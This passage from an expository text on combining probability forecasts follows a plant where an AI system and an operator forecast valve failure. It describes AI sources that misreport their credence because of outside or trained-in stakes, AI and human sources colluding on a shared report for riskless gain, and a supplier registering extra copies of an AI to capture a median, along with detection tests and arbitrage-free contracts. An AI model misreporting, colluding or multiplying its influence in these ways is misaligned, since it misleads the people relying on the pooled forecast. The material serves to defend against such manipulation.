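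A stake the source already has is the hardest to deal with. If the pooler knows the size of the stake, the pooler can deduct it. If the pooler doesn't know it, no finite budget guarantees honesty, and the pooler has to limit how far any one source can move the result.

Doubling the scores helps show where a stake comes from. If an outside stake in a higher or lower pool causes the shift, the shift should halve. If the shift comes from scoring the source on the pool's accuracy, it should stay the same, because the source's gain and loss from lying both double. It will also stay the same if the source doesn't respond to scores at all, which is a real possibility for an AI after training. The pooler can tell these last two cases apart by switching to a score on the source's own report. A stake from a third party should show up mainly in decisions that party profits from, such as those about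 valves the company sells. An AI's developer can test more directly by training a second version without the suspected reward and comparing the two versions' reports on the same sensor data.

### Will anyone know the outcome soon enough to score?

Payments and track records need outcomes, and they need many more of them when the event is rare. Suppose a source with credence $p$ reports $2p$. The lie costs it $sp^2$ per event on average, but the difference between its score and an honest source's also varies by chance, with a standard deviation of $2sp\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. For the average difference to be twice its standard error, the pooler needs about

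$$\frac{16(1-p)}{p}$$

outcomes.

| Event | Credence | Report | Outcomes needed | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty sensor reading, 100 forecasts a day | 0.10 | 0.20 | 144 | A day and a half |
| Valve failure, one forecast a week | 0.10 | 0.20 | 144 | Nearly 3 years |
| Serious accident, one forecast a year | 0.001 | 0.002 | About 16,000 | About 16,000 years |

Even with shared records from 400 similar plants, exposing the last lie would take 40 years. The immediate penalty is also a weak deterrent, since doubling a credence of 0.001 lowers the expected quadratic score by only a millionth of $s$. Even if a perfect forecast earns a million dollars, any gain above one dollar makes the lie worthwhile.

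Payments, track records and sealed scoring are therefore better suited to frequent events. Medians and open recommendations are better suited to rare disasters, because medians work without any outcome and the plant can investigate the reasons for a recommendation straight away. A source with an outside stake can still report the result it wants under a median, so for a rare disaster the pooler may only be able to limit the damage.

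*Peer prediction* methods pay for reports when nobody ever learns the outcome. They rely on the correlation between what different sources know, and reward each source according to how its report relates to the others'. Sources that can agree on their answers in advance would benefit from this. Wüthrich and colleagues say they know of no such method that deals with outside stakes. They mention a hybrid in which participants can claim that the pooled number is wrong, and the pooler can then pay for an expensive check of the truth. At the plant, that could mean taking the valve apart.

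To decide whether scoring is realistic, a pooler can divide the number of outcomes it needs by the number it expects each year. If that would take decades, the pooler can look for a more frequent event that tends to come before the disaster, such as a small leak, and check against other plants' records whether leaks predict accidents. But a source that reports honestly about leaks might still lie about an explosion, where it has much more at stake.

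### Are the sources separate?

Paying each source on its own report relies on the sources not cooperating. In 1983, the decision theorist Simon French observed that experts with different probabilities can agree on a false report and earn more in total whatever happens. At the plant, the AI and the operator could do this by both reporting their average, 0.25.

| Reports | Total score if the valve fails | Total score if it holds |
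|---|---|---|
| Honest: 0.40 and 0.10 | $0.830s$ | $1.830s$ |
| Both report 0.25 | $0.875s$ | $1.875s$ |

The total rises by $0.045s$ in both cases, because the quadratic score penalizes the spread between their reports and the agreement removes it. They can split this gain equally if the operator passes $0.225s$ to the AI when the valve fails and the AI passes $0.075s$ to the operator when it holds. Each then ends up $0.0225s$ better off than with honest reports. SangIn Chun and Ross Shachter later named this riskless gain *arbitrage* and showed that every strictly proper score allows it whenever the experts disagree.

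With an equal-weight linear pool, the agreement leaves the pooled probability at 0.25, so the pooler loses only the extra pay. In other cases it loses more. The agreement raises the pooled probability from 0.16 to 0.25 if the pooler gives the operator a weight of 0.8, and lowers it from 0.40 to 0.25 if the pooler takes the median of the two reports and a phantom report at 0.5. A pooler that keeps track records can't learn which source is better if both always report the same number. It also can't work out their original credences from the shared report, because any shared report between about 0.24 and 0.29 would guarantee the pair a gain.

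Neyman and Roughgarden (2021) show in *Strictly Proper Contract Functions Can Be Arbitrage-Free* that the pooler can prevent these certain gains by making each source's pay depend on the others' reports. With two sources, each earns its own score minus the other's. A source can't change the other's score, so it still does best by reporting honestly. The two payments always add up to zero, so the sources have nothing to gain by cooperating. At the plant, the operator pays the AI $0.45s$ if the valve fails, and the AI pays the operator $0.15s$ if the valve holds.

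With $m$ sources, a group of any size might cooperate, so a zero total isn't enough. Neyman and Roughgarden use the quadratic score in the form $S = 1-2(r-x)^2$ and pay source $i$

$$S_i-(m-1)^2\,S_{\text{others}}+\alpha\,p_{\text{others}}.$$

$S_{\text{others}}$ is the score that the average of the other reports would earn, and $p_{\text{others}}$ is the probability that this average gave to what happened. For a yes-or-no event, the constant $\alpha$ must be either negative or at least $4(m-1)^2$. The first two terms make a group's total pay depend only on the average of its members' reports. The last term ensures that if the group moves that average, it loses money under at least one of the two outcomes.

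This guarantee has drawbacks. A source earns more when the others do badly, so the AI has a reason to keep useful sensor data from the operator. With 20 sources, the multiplier $(m-1)^2$ is 361, and nearly all the variation in a source's pay can come from the others' reports. On a fixed budget, the reward for a source's own accuracy has to shrink, leaving less to offset an outside stake.

The contracts also rule out only gains that are certain. If three sources all have a credence of 0.5, each expects to earn 1.5 more if they all report 1, even though a source's own score can be at most 1. Each of them would want to take that gamble. It would move the pooled probability from 0.50 to 1, which is far worse for the pooler than French's agreement to report the average. Two sources on the zero-sum contract can't do this, because their total is fixed. Neyman and Roughgarden leave open whether any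 strictly proper scheme for more than two sources prevents it.

Copies of one AI don't need an agreement of this kind, since they already share a credence. They gain influence because the rule counts each copy's report separately. Suppose the AI reports 0.40, the operator 0.10 and an outside expert 0.20. The plain median is 0.20 and the plant keeps running. If the supplier registers two more copies of the AI, the reports are 0.10, 0.20, 0.40, 0.40 and 0.40, and the median is 0.40. The plant shuts down even though every report is honest. With three of the five reports, the supplier can set the median to any value, but it could move an equal-weight average only between 0.06 and 0.66. An operating company can do the same with staff. If it sends three employees who all report 0, the median is 0 even when the AI and the expert both report 0.95.

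Computer scientists call the use of fake identities a *sybil attack*. Nehama, Todo and Yokoo (2018), in *Manipulation-resistant facility location mechanisms for ZV-line graphs*, point out that the median resists false reports by individuals and groups, but a participant can gain by casting several identical ballots. Choosing a location on a line is the same problem as choosing a probability between 0 and 1. Todo, Iwasaki and Yokoo, in *False-name-proof Mechanism Design without Money*, worked out which deterministic rules resist extra identities. Those that also treat all reports alike and never choose a result that everyone would want to change keep the result at a fixed default unless every report lies on the same side of it, like a median with all its phantom reports in one place. In *Characterization of False-name-proof Facility Location Mechanisms*, they show that such rules always resist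 coalitions as well.

With a default of 0.20, extra copies of the AI can't close the plant, because the operator's 0.10 keeps the pool at 0.20. But a single low report can then block any alarm, and Nehama and colleagues warn that rules of this kind can produce a result extremely far from what almost everyone wants. Counting one report for each company or person that controls sources is usually better, though this is harder when two suppliers built their systems on the same underlying model.

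The other responses also have to account for copies of a source. If the pooler pays every source for accuracy, each copy adds another payment. If every new source starts with an equal share of the weight, a supplier gains influence by registering more systems, so new copies should split the supplier's existing weight.

Two tests help show whether sources are separate. The pooler can compare their past errors, since two systems that are wrong in the same weeks and in the same direction add little to each other. During a drill, the pooler can also give one source a false reading and see whether another source's report changes. If the report changes, the two are sharing information or one is copying the other. Neither test shows who controls the sources, so the plant also needs records of ownership and employment.

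### The five responses compared

The table sets the five responses against the four questions.

| Response | Can the rule stay secret? | Where does the stake come from? | Will the outcome arrive in time? | Are the sources separate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rule that false reports can't exploit | Works in public | Honest if sources only want the pool at their credence; otherwise limits the damage | Needs no outcome | Copies can capture a median |
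| Pay for accuracy | No need if the pooler deducts a known stake; otherwise secrecy shrinks lies | Handles known stakes and some bribes, but not an unknown stake in full | Needs outcomes, and penalties are tiny for rare events | Sources that disagree can profit by agreeing on a report |
| Past accuracy sets influence | Doesn't depend on secrecy | Works on sources that want influence; weak if one decision matters more | Needs many outcomes of the same kind | New copies must not bring new weight |
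| Score only where reports can't affect the outcome | Rule can be public, but not the choice of sealed weeks | Removes stakes created by scoring, but not outside ones | Needs the outcome on the scored occasions | Pooler must seal all copies in the same weeks |
| Sources correct for the rule's errors | Sources must know the rule | Safe only without an outside stake, or with a separate recommendation that people check | Not needed to correct, but useful for checking | Sources must know who else is correcting |
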